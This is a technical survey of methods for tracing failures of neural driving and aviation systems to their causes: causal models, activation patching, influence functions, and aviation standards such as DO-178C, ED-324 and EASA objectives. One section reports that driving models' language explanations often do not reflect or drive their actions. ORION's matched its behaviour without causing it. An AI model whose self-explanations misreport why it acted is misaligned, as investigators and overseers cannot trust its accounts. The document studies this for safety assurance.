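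A program inferred a structural causal model from a table of 79,840 rows, repeating the inference on ten splits of the data. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the model connected brightness, darkness and noise to the change in path in all ten splits, but never included the other four alterations. Relaxing the threshold to 0.05 added fog, but motion blur, rain and blocked sensors were still missing at 0.10, even though they do affect the path. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the omission to the statistical test, which had little signal to detect because the effects were smaller and at least 92% of the entries in the relevant columns were zero.

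A direct comparison of clean and altered clips found all seven effects and did better than the fitted causal model. It is a simple experiment at Pearl's second level, and a manufacturer that can replay its recordings should probably start with it.

The most discouraging result was for diagnosis, which is what an accident investigator needs. A program given downstream signals identified the alteration that caused them in 30.4% of cases, slightly worse than the 30.8% it would have achieved by always guessing the most common alteration.

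One case shows how each method can go wrong. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed, and a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32.37 metres on the study's measure, more than twice the 75th percentile for all cases. SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth and placed four features of the path's shape in its top five. Those features describe the result of the failure, so an engineer working down the list would have started with symptoms. The causal model had access to a record of the change, but the anomaly it had learned to recognise was also a symptom. The language trace did not change, but the researchers selected such cases partly on that basis.

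The causal model received the top score for separating root causes from symptoms, but here its learned output was a symptom. An output can have the required form and still be wrong. For example, a diagram with an arrow from headlights to misses would have the right form for H1 whether or not the arrow was correct. The study makes the same point and describes checking the content as the open challenge.

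Even a perfect result in this pilot would have identified only a triggering condition, such as darkness, and not the underlying flaw in the training data.

### Whether a language trace names the real cause

Language traces received a P for naming a root cause, and several other studies from 2026 bear on whether that rating is justified. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) altered the images given to Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, in eight ways. When the model's explanation changed, its path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The correlation between changes in explanation and changes in path was 0.99 across the averages for the eight alterations, but only 0.53 across individual cases. Used as an alarm, a changed explanation caught 64.7% of the large deviations. Detecting the change required comparison with a clean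 copy of each image, which a car on the road would not have.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj call this link correlational, because the text and the path may both depend on something earlier in the network. The model also produced phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence when the images were badly corrupted. In the accident at dusk, such a phrase would suggest that the model had not detected the person, but it would not explain why.

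Testing whether the text influences the path requires changing the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models, for example by replacing a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. Any edit can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The remaining changes in the path were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

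*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even stronger result for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version. Explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration led to nearly identical paths as long as the model had images or the car's recent motion. But *VLADriveBench* (2026) finds that the same model's text does influence its actions. The studies used different tests and driving scenes, which may explain the disagreement. *VLADriveBench* also finds that another model, ORION, wrote explanations that matched its actions well but did not influence them. Agreement between an explanation and the car's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the explanation gives the cause.

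In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they cited things that the images did not support. Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 did not match the planned path. A rating of P for naming "cause candidates" seems about right, provided that investigators treat them as candidates.

### How far the scores can be trusted

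Priyadershi and colleagues scored all six methods themselves, and no independent scoring seems to have appeared. The studies of language traces test one class of method and do not repeat the scoring. Changing the structural causal model's mark from S to F on one incident criterion could reduce the gap to (6 − 4)/8, or 25%, which is below the 30% threshold. Priyadershi and colleagues propose that two or three outside raters score everything without seeing the original marks, and they have committed in advance to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

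A more basic objection is that the clauses may not use "cause" in Pearl's sense. The authors list five criteria that depend on their own interpretation (H2, H3, I2, D2 and D3), all from the three stages where they find causal methods necessary. Without I2, the gap for incident investigation would still be at least (6 − 4)/6, or 33%. But the objection also applies to criteria taken directly from the text. If an assessor needs only a well-reasoned account, an engineer could base it on a SHAP list or a heat map, and causal methods would no longer be necessary.

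Methods that fail the criteria can still make an investigation quicker. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) argues that explanations can improve safety as well as public trust. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review that predates ISO/PAS 8800, describes them as essential for debugging and auditing. The pilot gives some support for this. When the language trace did not change, SHAP placed the true alteration among its top five features 52.9% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that 27% of the paths that contradicted a reliable trace were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched. An investigator could use either result to decide which recordings to examine first, then alter the suspected cause and replay them.

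## Tracing a failure to the scene, the network and the training data

An investigator can change a suspected cause in the scene around the car, the values inside the network, or the training data. For the dusk accident, changing the scene shows when the detector misses people, changing the internal values shows where in the network detection fails, and changing the training data shows which images or labels caused the failure.

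### Sufficient and necessary explanations of a crash

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between reproducing a failure and avoiding it. Their test case is a simulated car, steered by a neural network, that has to reach the end of a track without hitting anything. After a crash, they rerun the simulation with some obstacles removed and check whether the car fails in the same way. They define two kinds of explanation:

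- A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. In their example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
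| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation of the crash, but removing only obstacle 3 would not prevent it, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Obstacles 1 and 3 together are a necessary explanation because removing both prevents the crash, although they do not cause this crash on their own. Removing obstacle 6 would obviously prevent it too, but Yaacov and colleagues set that answer aside as uninteresting.

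One crash can have several necessary explanations. Obstacle 5 is in both sufficient sets, so removing it might also prevent the crash. Only another run could confirm this, because removing an obstacle may change the car's path.

With 19 obstacles there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible subsets, so the researchers use an algorithm to shorten the search:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, 50 in the main tests, and keep the minimal sets that change the outcome.
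2. Give each obstacle a responsibility score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest of those sets that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 would each score 1/2 if the sampling found that pair.
3. Remove obstacles from the original scene in order of score until the outcome changes.
4. Test subsets of the removed obstacles to find a minimal one.

Poor sampling makes the search longer but does not make the answer wrong, provided that some removal prevents the crash.

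Yaacov and colleagues tested 1,500 crashes in two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. The algorithm needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied a lot. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles it took 66 runs instead of 300, while on a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles it took 324 instead of 340.

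They then looked for small changes that would avoid each crash, moving only obstacles from a necessary explanation. With 400 runs per crash, this always worked in LiteRacer, but so did random changes. In MetaDrive, it worked more often than random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. It also found the smallest changes in almost every setting.

The method needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights, so a car maker could use it on a detector from a supplier. For the dusk accident, the removable elements might be the wheelchair, the low light, a parked car and the glare of oncoming headlights. Engineers would replace each with something neutral, such as daylight for the low light. If the wheelchair and the low light were the only candidates, engineers could test all four combinations themselves, so the algorithm is more useful when there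 are many candidates.

The search can only find causes among the elements that somebody listed, and the simulated images have to be realistic enough for the network to fail on them. The algorithm also counts the original failure as avoided even if the new outcome is unsafe, such as when the car avoids obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4 instead.

### Replacing values inside the network

To find out where a network goes wrong, investigators can use activation patching, the technique behind the causal tracing of GPT-2 XL. They store the activations, which are the values that the network's units compute, from a run on an image it handles correctly. They then insert one or more of these into a run on the failing image and see whether the output changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the effect as

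effect = M(failing run with stored values inserted) − M(failing run)

where M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "person". Suppose engineers stage the dusk scene again in daylight and the score is 0.85 instead of 0.31. They copy one group of activations from the daylight run into the dusk run, and the score rises to 0.70. The group has recovered (0.70 − 0.31)/(0.85 − 0.31), or about 72%, of the difference. Copying a whole layer would be less informative. In a simple network, everything later depends only on that layer, so the score would return to 0.85 automatically. Every measurement also takes another run, which adds up in a large network.

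In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied a similar intervention to GTRS, a driving model that scores many candidate paths and picks the best one. GTRS predicts separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic-light compliance and other aspects of driving. Since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses the activations as 256 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. They interpreted each feature mainly by looking at the scenes that activated it most.

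They first ranked the features with a fast gradient-based estimate. Then they set each leading candidate to its average value and measured how much every score changed. The second step is important because the fast estimate has known errors, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists. For example, effects of opposite sign can cancel out.

One feature that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned this because a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a traffic light. This would be an accidental cue, like the snow behind the bear. The intervention shows that the feature affects the score, but their explanation of how the model learned this is still an inference. Engineers could test part of it by removing the car from some images while leaving the traffic light unchanged.

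Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to correct the model without retraining it. They switched off three other features, one of which seemed to have a bad influence on several scores, while the other two were closely correlated with it:

| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
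| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the gain over the original model is smaller than it appears in the table. The car also made less progress. The three features may have caused risky driving, or switching them off may simply have made the car more cautious. The correction does not test the finding about the car ahead, because traffic-light compliance was already almost perfect.

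Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, ran a more direct check on a smaller, single-camera model. They edited only the image, for instance turning a green light red, and recorded which features changed. In a separate experiment, they increased each of those features by hand and measured how much harder the car braked. A feature that helps the car stop at red lights should respond to the edit and increase braking.

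The two directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. This alignment looks weak for diagnosis, although Gagvani and colleagues describe it as moderate. An investigator who found a feature that reacts to wheelchairs could not assume that it affects braking. The tests also used only recorded drives, in which the car's actions do not change what happens next.

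Studies of perception show that tracing may explain only part of a failure. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. When the original image contained three objects, inserting activations from the correct run changed one wrong answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes image classifiers that represent the object correctly in some parts of the image but still give the background as the final answer. The dusk detector could fail in the same way if its middle layers represented the wheelchair user but its output left the person out. Engineers would then know roughly where the information disappears, but *How Far Is Too Far?* does not establish the causal mechanism.

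Investigators also need controls. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models, checked that a run with nothing replaced gave exactly the original output. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) takes activations only from examples whose correct answer differs from that of the failing example, because otherwise a patch might copy the answer across. The daylight image breaks this rule, since its correct answer is also "person". Engineers could insert the same activations into an image of an empty road. If the network then marks a person there, the patch probably copied the answer rather than repairing the processing.

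Even a well-controlled patch does not prove what caused a failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a patch can succeed when the patched variable is only one of several causes, and can fail even when the variable is relevant. Several parts of a network may do the same job, and the inserted values may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Influence functions and the retraining test

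The most direct way to find out what one training image did is to remove it, train again and compare the two networks. Doing this for each of a million images would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the network that already exists:

change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here f is the loss on the failing case, ℓ is the loss on the training example z, n is the number of training examples and θ is the weights. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how training on z would change the weights, and ∇f describes how the loss on the failing case changes when the weights do. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

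Suppose a network has a single weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 4, ∇ℓ = −6 and n = 1,000. The formula gives 2 × ¼ × (−6) / 1,000 = −0.003. Removing the example would lower the loss on the failing case by about 0.003, so the example was slightly harmful.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. The formula also needs an example to score, so if the problem is missing wheelchair images, developers have to supply candidates. They can then estimate the effect of adding them by reversing the sign.

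*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to trace a robot arm's failures to the human demonstrations it learned from. The arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if it was free and vertically if another book lay on top. The training data contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often than vertical ones against a white background. In tests against a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts.

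Agia and colleagues scored each demonstration by its estimated influence on success and failure in 25 recorded attempts. The scores pointed to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers filtered the data by score and retrained, the arm succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts, up from 11. A rival method, which compares what the robot encounters in failed and successful attempts, pointed to the stacked book instead. The book was involved in the failures, but the robot was supposed to cope with it. The researchers had built the link with the background into the data, so unlike an accident investigator, they knew the right answer in advance.

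The retraining makes this result convincing. An influence score is a prediction about what would happen without certain data, and retraining without that data tests the prediction directly. Chance affects the starting weights and the order of the images, so training on the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. The test therefore needs several runs, as well as comparison runs that remove the same amount of data at random.

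All this takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing just 50 examples one at a time, using 50 random seeds and training 51 models for each, or 2,550 in all. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation. It removes random groups of examples, retrains a few times per group, and correlates the predicted ranking of effects with the observed one. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the predicted ranking is no better than chance.

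### How well the estimates agree with retraining

Predictions can agree very well with retraining if developers control the randomness. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixed the starting weights and data order, then calculated the influence exactly by working back through every training step. For an image classifier with a random 1% of its training data removed, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

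This did not carry over to a longer training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on small language models learning arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, many scores became too large for the computer to represent. Even after the researchers limited the size of the scores, the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is near chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, it was 0.86 to 0.99. A manufacturer that saved the weights at intervals could check such windows, but the check would not cover what the network learned before the window began.

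Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual blocks of data hardly carried over to a training run with another seed (the correlation was at most 0.09), though patterns for whole families of data did. When they deleted all the worked examples and trained again, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. For the dusk accident, this suggests testing a category, such as all images with unlabelled wheelchair users, before attributing the accident to particular images.

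Another way to check the estimates is to plant a known flaw and search for it. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put faulty demonstrations into the training data of six simulated controllers, including a heating system and a chemical reactor. They measured the chance that a faulty demonstration ranks above a sound one; random guessing would give 0.5. Their adapted influence functions beat the standard kind in 18 of 24 settings. For a pendulum, the adapted functions scored 1.00 when 5% or 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, but 0.53 at 15%. With only three seeds per setting, the results varied widely.

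Results for finding wrong labels are similarly mixed. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, then examined the ten images ranked as most harmful to the prediction for a misclassified case. All ten had wrong labels in the handwritten-digit example, but only three did in the chest X-ray example. Random selection would find two on average, so the X-ray example is weak evidence that the method works on realistic images.

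Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the texts that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions identified those texts. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. Engineers can reasonably use influence scores to choose which data to inspect, but they should retrain the model before naming a cause.

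### Why several causes can fit one failure

Sometimes either of two causes is enough to produce a failure, as with obstacles 1 and 3. Removing them one at a time then has no effect, so both seem irrelevant. The same can happen with training data. If 200 similar images lack a box around the wheelchair user, correcting one will change almost nothing, although all 200 together may explain the miss. Investigators therefore have to test groups of candidates as well as single ones.

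Other causes act at different stages of the same causal chain. Agia and colleagues trained a robot to move a bin under a shelf-like cover. The training data had two demonstrations of sliding the bin for every one of lifting it into place. When they shifted the weight inside the bin, the robot always slid it and failed every time. Both the shifted weight and the imbalance in the data caused the failures. Filtering the demonstrations raised the success rate to between 84% and 88% with the weight still shifted.

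Three explanations of the dusk accident could likewise all be correct. In the chain from ISO/PAS 8800, low light would be the triggering condition, a feature that depends on walking legs would be the functional insufficiency, and missing labels would be the root cause.

### New failures after retraining

A retrained network that now detects the wheelchair user may miss people whom the old one detected. Suppose the old network misses people in 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses people in 80. If 50 of these failures are common to both networks, retraining has corrected 50 failures and introduced 30 new ones. The average miss rate has fallen, but some people are now at greater risk.

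Both the change in the data and chance contribute to this. On one of the simulated tasks in Agia and colleagues' study, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. Removing data also changes the proportions of what remains. When Lee and colleagues deleted web text, the share of arithmetic rose from 50% to 57.1% and the model solved 15 more problems. This does not show that the web text was harmful, because the larger share of arithmetic could explain the gain.

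Few studies seem to have measured such regressions directly in driving networks, so it is hard to say how common they are. A manufacturer can look for them by running the old and new networks on the same test images and comparing the results image by image, not only on average. It should also train several networks on the unchanged data. If new misses are about as frequent in those networks as in the corrected one, the correction is probably not the cause. Switching off internal features avoids retraining, but the loss of progress in GTRS shows that this has side effects too.

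### Technical preconditions for analysability

These experiments are only possible if the manufacturer has prepared for them:

| What investigators need | What it allows | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Replaying the failure and altering the scene step by step | They have to reconstruct the scene, and the network may not fail on the reconstruction |
| The exact model version, with the software that prepares its images | Experiments on the network that failed | Another version may fail for a different reason or not at all |
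| Repeatable inference | Attributing a changed output to the change they made | They have to repeat every run and compare averages |
| Retained training data and records, including labels, data order, random seeds and saved intermediate weights | Influence estimates and retraining | They can find a weakness but not test where it came from |
| Interfaces for reading and replacing internal values | Activation patching | They can only vary the inputs |
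| A way to test a proposed cause, such as a simulator or computing capacity for retraining, and a criterion for when the failure has gone | Confirming or rejecting a candidate | The cause stays a guess, however plausible |

None of these requires people to understand the individual weights. Developers can also design models to be easier to probe. Motzkus and Bernhard found GTRS easier to inspect than another driving model, iPad, because GTRS has a separate output for each aspect of driving. In the braking system, separate outputs for "something is there" and "it is a person" would at least show which of the two judgements failed at dusk.

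A component can meet only some of these conditions. If a supplier keeps the weights and training data to itself, the car maker can still replay the dusk image and vary the scene, but only the supplier can retrain the component to test whether missing images or missing labels caused the failure.

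## Aviation standards and the draft ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation has strict rules for linking each part of a program to its purpose. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by the US organisation RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Learned components do not fit these rules well, and since 2019 a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International has been writing a standard for them.

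### How DO-178C makes software analysable

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew when it is flying low with the landing gear up. As developers turn this requirement into a program, they record links between the levels:

```
System requirement       Warn the crew of a low approach with the gear up
High-level requirement   Give the warning below 500 feet unless the gear is down
Low-level requirement    Set warn when height < 500 and gear_down is false
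Source code              if (height < 500 && !gear_down) warn = true;
Object code              Instructions that compare, branch and store
```

If a crew gets no warning at 450 feet, an engineer might find that the source code sets the warning threshold at 400 feet. If the threshold in the low-level requirement is 500 feet, the programmer made the mistake. If it is also 400 feet, the mistake was made earlier, and other code based on the same requirement may share it. The engineer can therefore use the links to find the step where the fault entered, as well as the line to change.

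The aircraft runs object code, which a compiler produces from the source code. Compilers sometimes add instructions that do not correspond to any source line, such as a check that an index is within range. At level A, developers have to identify and verify these additions.

The rules on structural coverage resemble those in IEC 61508. Tests must run every statement at level C, take every decision both ways at level B, and show at level A that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests achieve this for the warning:

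| Height | Gear | Warning | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | Up | Yes | Starting point |
| 600 feet | Up | No | Height alone changes the outcome |
| 400 feet | Down | No | The gear alone changes the outcome |

Developers derive these tests from the requirements, not from the code. If coverage analysis shows that the tests never execute a line, usually a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains unintended functions.

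Developers also write a problem report for each problem they find. When the software is ready for approval, the applicant lists the problem reports that are still open and the effects of each problem. After an incident, investigators can check whether the manufacturer already knew of the problem.

### The 2021 statement of concerns

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the joint committee's statement of concerns, assessed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with a typical way of developing machine learning. The committee summarised its conclusions in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting. According to the slides, people design conventional software for other people to understand and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements. The committee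 contrasts this with a learned model, whose complex design people cannot directly understand and whose low-level design, which the machine develops, does not trace directly to functional needs.

The effect is easiest to see level by level. Take a landing aid that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway:

| Level in DO-178C | Counterpart in the landing aid | Link to the level above |
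|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Find the runway from three kilometres away in daylight | Starting point |
| High-level requirement | Required accuracy, specification of the training data | Yes |
| Low-level requirement | None, since training sets the weights | No |
| Source code | Program that multiplies and adds | Only to the network's general design |
| Object code | Compiled version of that program | Yes |

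Engineers can trace the requirements down to a data specification and the object code up to the weights, but they cannot trace the weights back to the data specification. If the landing aid misses a wet runway in low sun, they therefore cannot tell at which step the fault entered.

Coverage also loses its second use, which is to reveal unintended behaviour. A network might recognise runways partly by the mown grass beside them, but this would not show up as unexecuted code because it uses the same multiplications as everything else the network does.

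*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also lists ARP4754A, for aircraft systems, and DO-200B, for aeronautical data, as insufficient. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly observes that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. However, both of the committee's points include the word "directly", which leaves room for indirect methods, such as experiments on a network's internal values or training data.

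### The machine-learning constituent and the limit to level C

The committee's new standard has two names, ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. The August 2025 slides describe Draft 7, which is built around the "machine learning constituent". A constituent is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of one piece. Its boundary is where conventional system development ends and the process for machine learning begins.

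The boundary should help investigators locate a failure. If the records show that a clear image went in and no runway detection came out, the failure is inside the constituent. The constituent may include ordinary code, such as a program that crops and scales the image, which engineers can check by conventional methods. If that code is sound, the model is the remaining place to look for the cause.

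The development process is based on objectives. System-level requirements guide the model's performance, the quality of its data and the process itself. A failure's effect on safety determines which objectives apply and which documents developers must produce. The slides use the section on the machine learning life cycle as their example of objectives, with a caveat that the number may change.

Draft 7 restricts the first issue to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and to models that do not change in service. It also allows nothing above level C, or the equivalent grades for ground systems. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, which rates the consequences of each function failing or working incorrectly. If the result is above level C, they cannot use the standard. The maker of a landing aid that could cause a crash by itself would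 have to redesign the system, perhaps by adding an independent check on the aircraft's position. The committee presents the level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and it does reduce the harm an unexplained failure can do, although it does not make the cause easier to find.

The committee had planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but has postponed it. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the group's next meeting as 7 December 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments by April 2025, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

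Neither organisation seems to have published a list of changes since Draft 7. The title on EUROCAE's page has "considerations" where the slides had "guidelines", which may reflect a change in content. It is unclear whether the final version will keep the limits on learning methods and levels.

### What "correct and qualified" leaves for diagnosis

One sentence in the slides directly affects diagnosis by treating a deployed model as software, which must be either "correct and qualified" or neither. The sentence also allows a qualified model to have open problem reports. The same list treats the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failure. The committee probably means that a model's failures are systematic, which agrees with ISO/IEC TR 5469.

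But the slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Suppose the landing aid has to find the runway in 99.9% of test images, and it misses 6 out of 10,000. It scores 99.94% and qualifies. When it later misses a wet runway in low sun, there are at least three possible verdicts:

- The miss is one of the errors that the threshold allows, so the model is still correct.
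- The requirement also applies to each lighting condition separately, and the model falls short in low sun, so it was incorrect.
- The requirements do not cover wet runways in low sun, so the model is correct and the specification is inadequate.

An investigator who can choose between these two verdicts knows whether to examine the requirements or the model. But the first verdict gives the manufacturer a reason not to look for the cause, and the second does not identify it. In conventional software, investigators can usually trace even a rare wrong output to a correctable fault. A threshold for a learned model allows some wrong outputs in advance, without anyone knowing what they have in common.

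Open problem reports could partly make up for this. A report on conventional software can identify the faulty line of code, while one on the landing aid might describe a triggering condition, such as "misses wet runways in low sun". That would at least warn pilots and investigators. The slides do not specify whether the applicant must also explain the weakness.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

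Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers the explanation of failures in more detail. It is about AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). Each objective describes what an applicant "should" do, and many have an "anticipated means of compliance", a possible way to meet the objective. The paper is guidance, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

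EASA calls its development process learning assurance. Its objectives cover the conditions of use, data requirements, data collection and labelling, training, and transfer of the trained model to the hardware that will run it. After the landing aid's miss, investigators could check whether the specified conditions included wet runways and whether the developers had collected images of them. EASA acknowledges that this process may not give enough insight into the inner design of complex models such as neural networks.

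The paper therefore adds objectives for two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. "Development & post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Applicants should identify these people (EXP-01), establish what they need explained (EXP-02), and document suitable methods (EXP-03).

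Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. The list does not include finding the cause of a failure, although investigators are among the intended readers. Under EXP-03, EASA mentions methods such as saliency maps and images that strongly activate parts of a network, but describes them as illustrative because research is still changing. An applicant could meet the objective with a heat map that shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output but not why the network failed to detect a runway.

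Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 add a confidence level for each output and monitors for inputs, outputs and confidence. These would help if the landing aid encountered fog it was not designed for, but less if it gave a wrong output with high confidence in conditions within its specification.

### Recording what the system received and did

Objective EXP-09 asks applicants to provide the means to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after operation. EASA distinguishes three uses:

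| Use | Who needs the data | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation using the system | A flight data monitoring programme |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Checking whether inputs have drifted from those assumed in design |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Crash-protected flight recorders |

The third use is for investigations under Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the corresponding EU regulation. According to EASA, these investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, so investigators have good reason to look for causes.

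Under the means of compliance, recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. After an accident, investigators should be able to use the data to accurately reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour relevant to the event. Airborne systems need a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for a long time without power, and investigators need tools to convert the data into a readable form.

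This is much better than a log of detected faults, and firmer than TR 5469's suggestion to record field data "if conditions allow". EXP-09 does not require recording the network's internal values, but engineers can recompute them by replaying the inputs through the same version of the model.

The replay depends on how faithfully the system records its inputs. If the landing aid processes 20 images a second at 2 megabytes each, a ten-minute approach produces 24 gigabytes of images. A manufacturer might prefer to store compressed images, but the network could detect the runway in a compressed image after missing it in the original.

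EXP-09's objective includes the word "explain", but its means of compliance are mostly about reconstructing what happened. Investigators could know exactly what the camera filmed and what the network returned, and still not know why the network returned it. In the IEC's standard on root cause analysis, good records complete the step of establishing facts, but not the analysis and validation that follow.

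### EXP-17 on valid explanations

EASA's objective EXP-17 comes closest to requiring proof that an explanation is correct. For each output relevant to the user's task, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA does not define validity with the objective or provide a means of compliance, although it provides one for each of the neighbouring objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing.

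An applicant could test validity by intervention. Suppose the landing aid reports that it rejected an image because of glare. Engineers could remove the glare and run the network again. If the network still finds no runway, glare was not a sufficient explanation. They could also add glare to images in which the network finds the runway, to see whether glare has the claimed effect. But EXP-17 does not rule out asking pilots instead whether the explanations seem sensible. The driving model ORION, whose explanations matched its actions but did not influence them, might pass such a review.

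The guidance on relevance (EXP-12) is similarly open. It lists things an explanation might contain, including the logic behind the system's reasoning, such as a causal relationship, or the steps and the weight given to each factor. A ranked list like those SHAP produces could therefore be acceptable. EXP-17 also belongs to the objectives for end users, so it does not clearly apply to an explanation that engineers produce after an accident.

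### HF-06 and diagnosis by the system itself

Most standards leave diagnosis to people. Objective HF-06, however, applies to systems that collaborate closely with their users (Level 2B). It asks applicants to design these systems to identify the problem in complex, abnormal situations and "share the diagnosis including the root cause". The system should also propose a solution and describe the operational consequences.

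EASA's means of compliance describe a limited kind of diagnosis. The system should be able to detect whether it has stopped functioning, is functioning but giving inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. In EASA's example, an AI system that gives clearances to aircraft by radio should detect that its messages are not being sent and identify a broken transmitter as the root cause.

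Conventional self-tests can find a dead transmitter, but the landing aid's miss is a case of inappropriate output, and a network that fails to find a runway has no obvious way to detect the error. With a second sensor, the system could report that its camera and satellite position do not match. That would be useful to a pilot, but it is only a symptom for the engineer, who needs to know what to change in the model or its training. Even in EASA's example, replacing the transmitter restores the service without showing why the transmitter failed, so "root cause" here means something closer to the nearest broken part.

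HF-06 requires the system to record the problem and report it for technical staff to analyze later. Investigators could treat the system's diagnosis as a candidate cause and test it like any other.

### NPA 2025-07 and the state of the rulemaking

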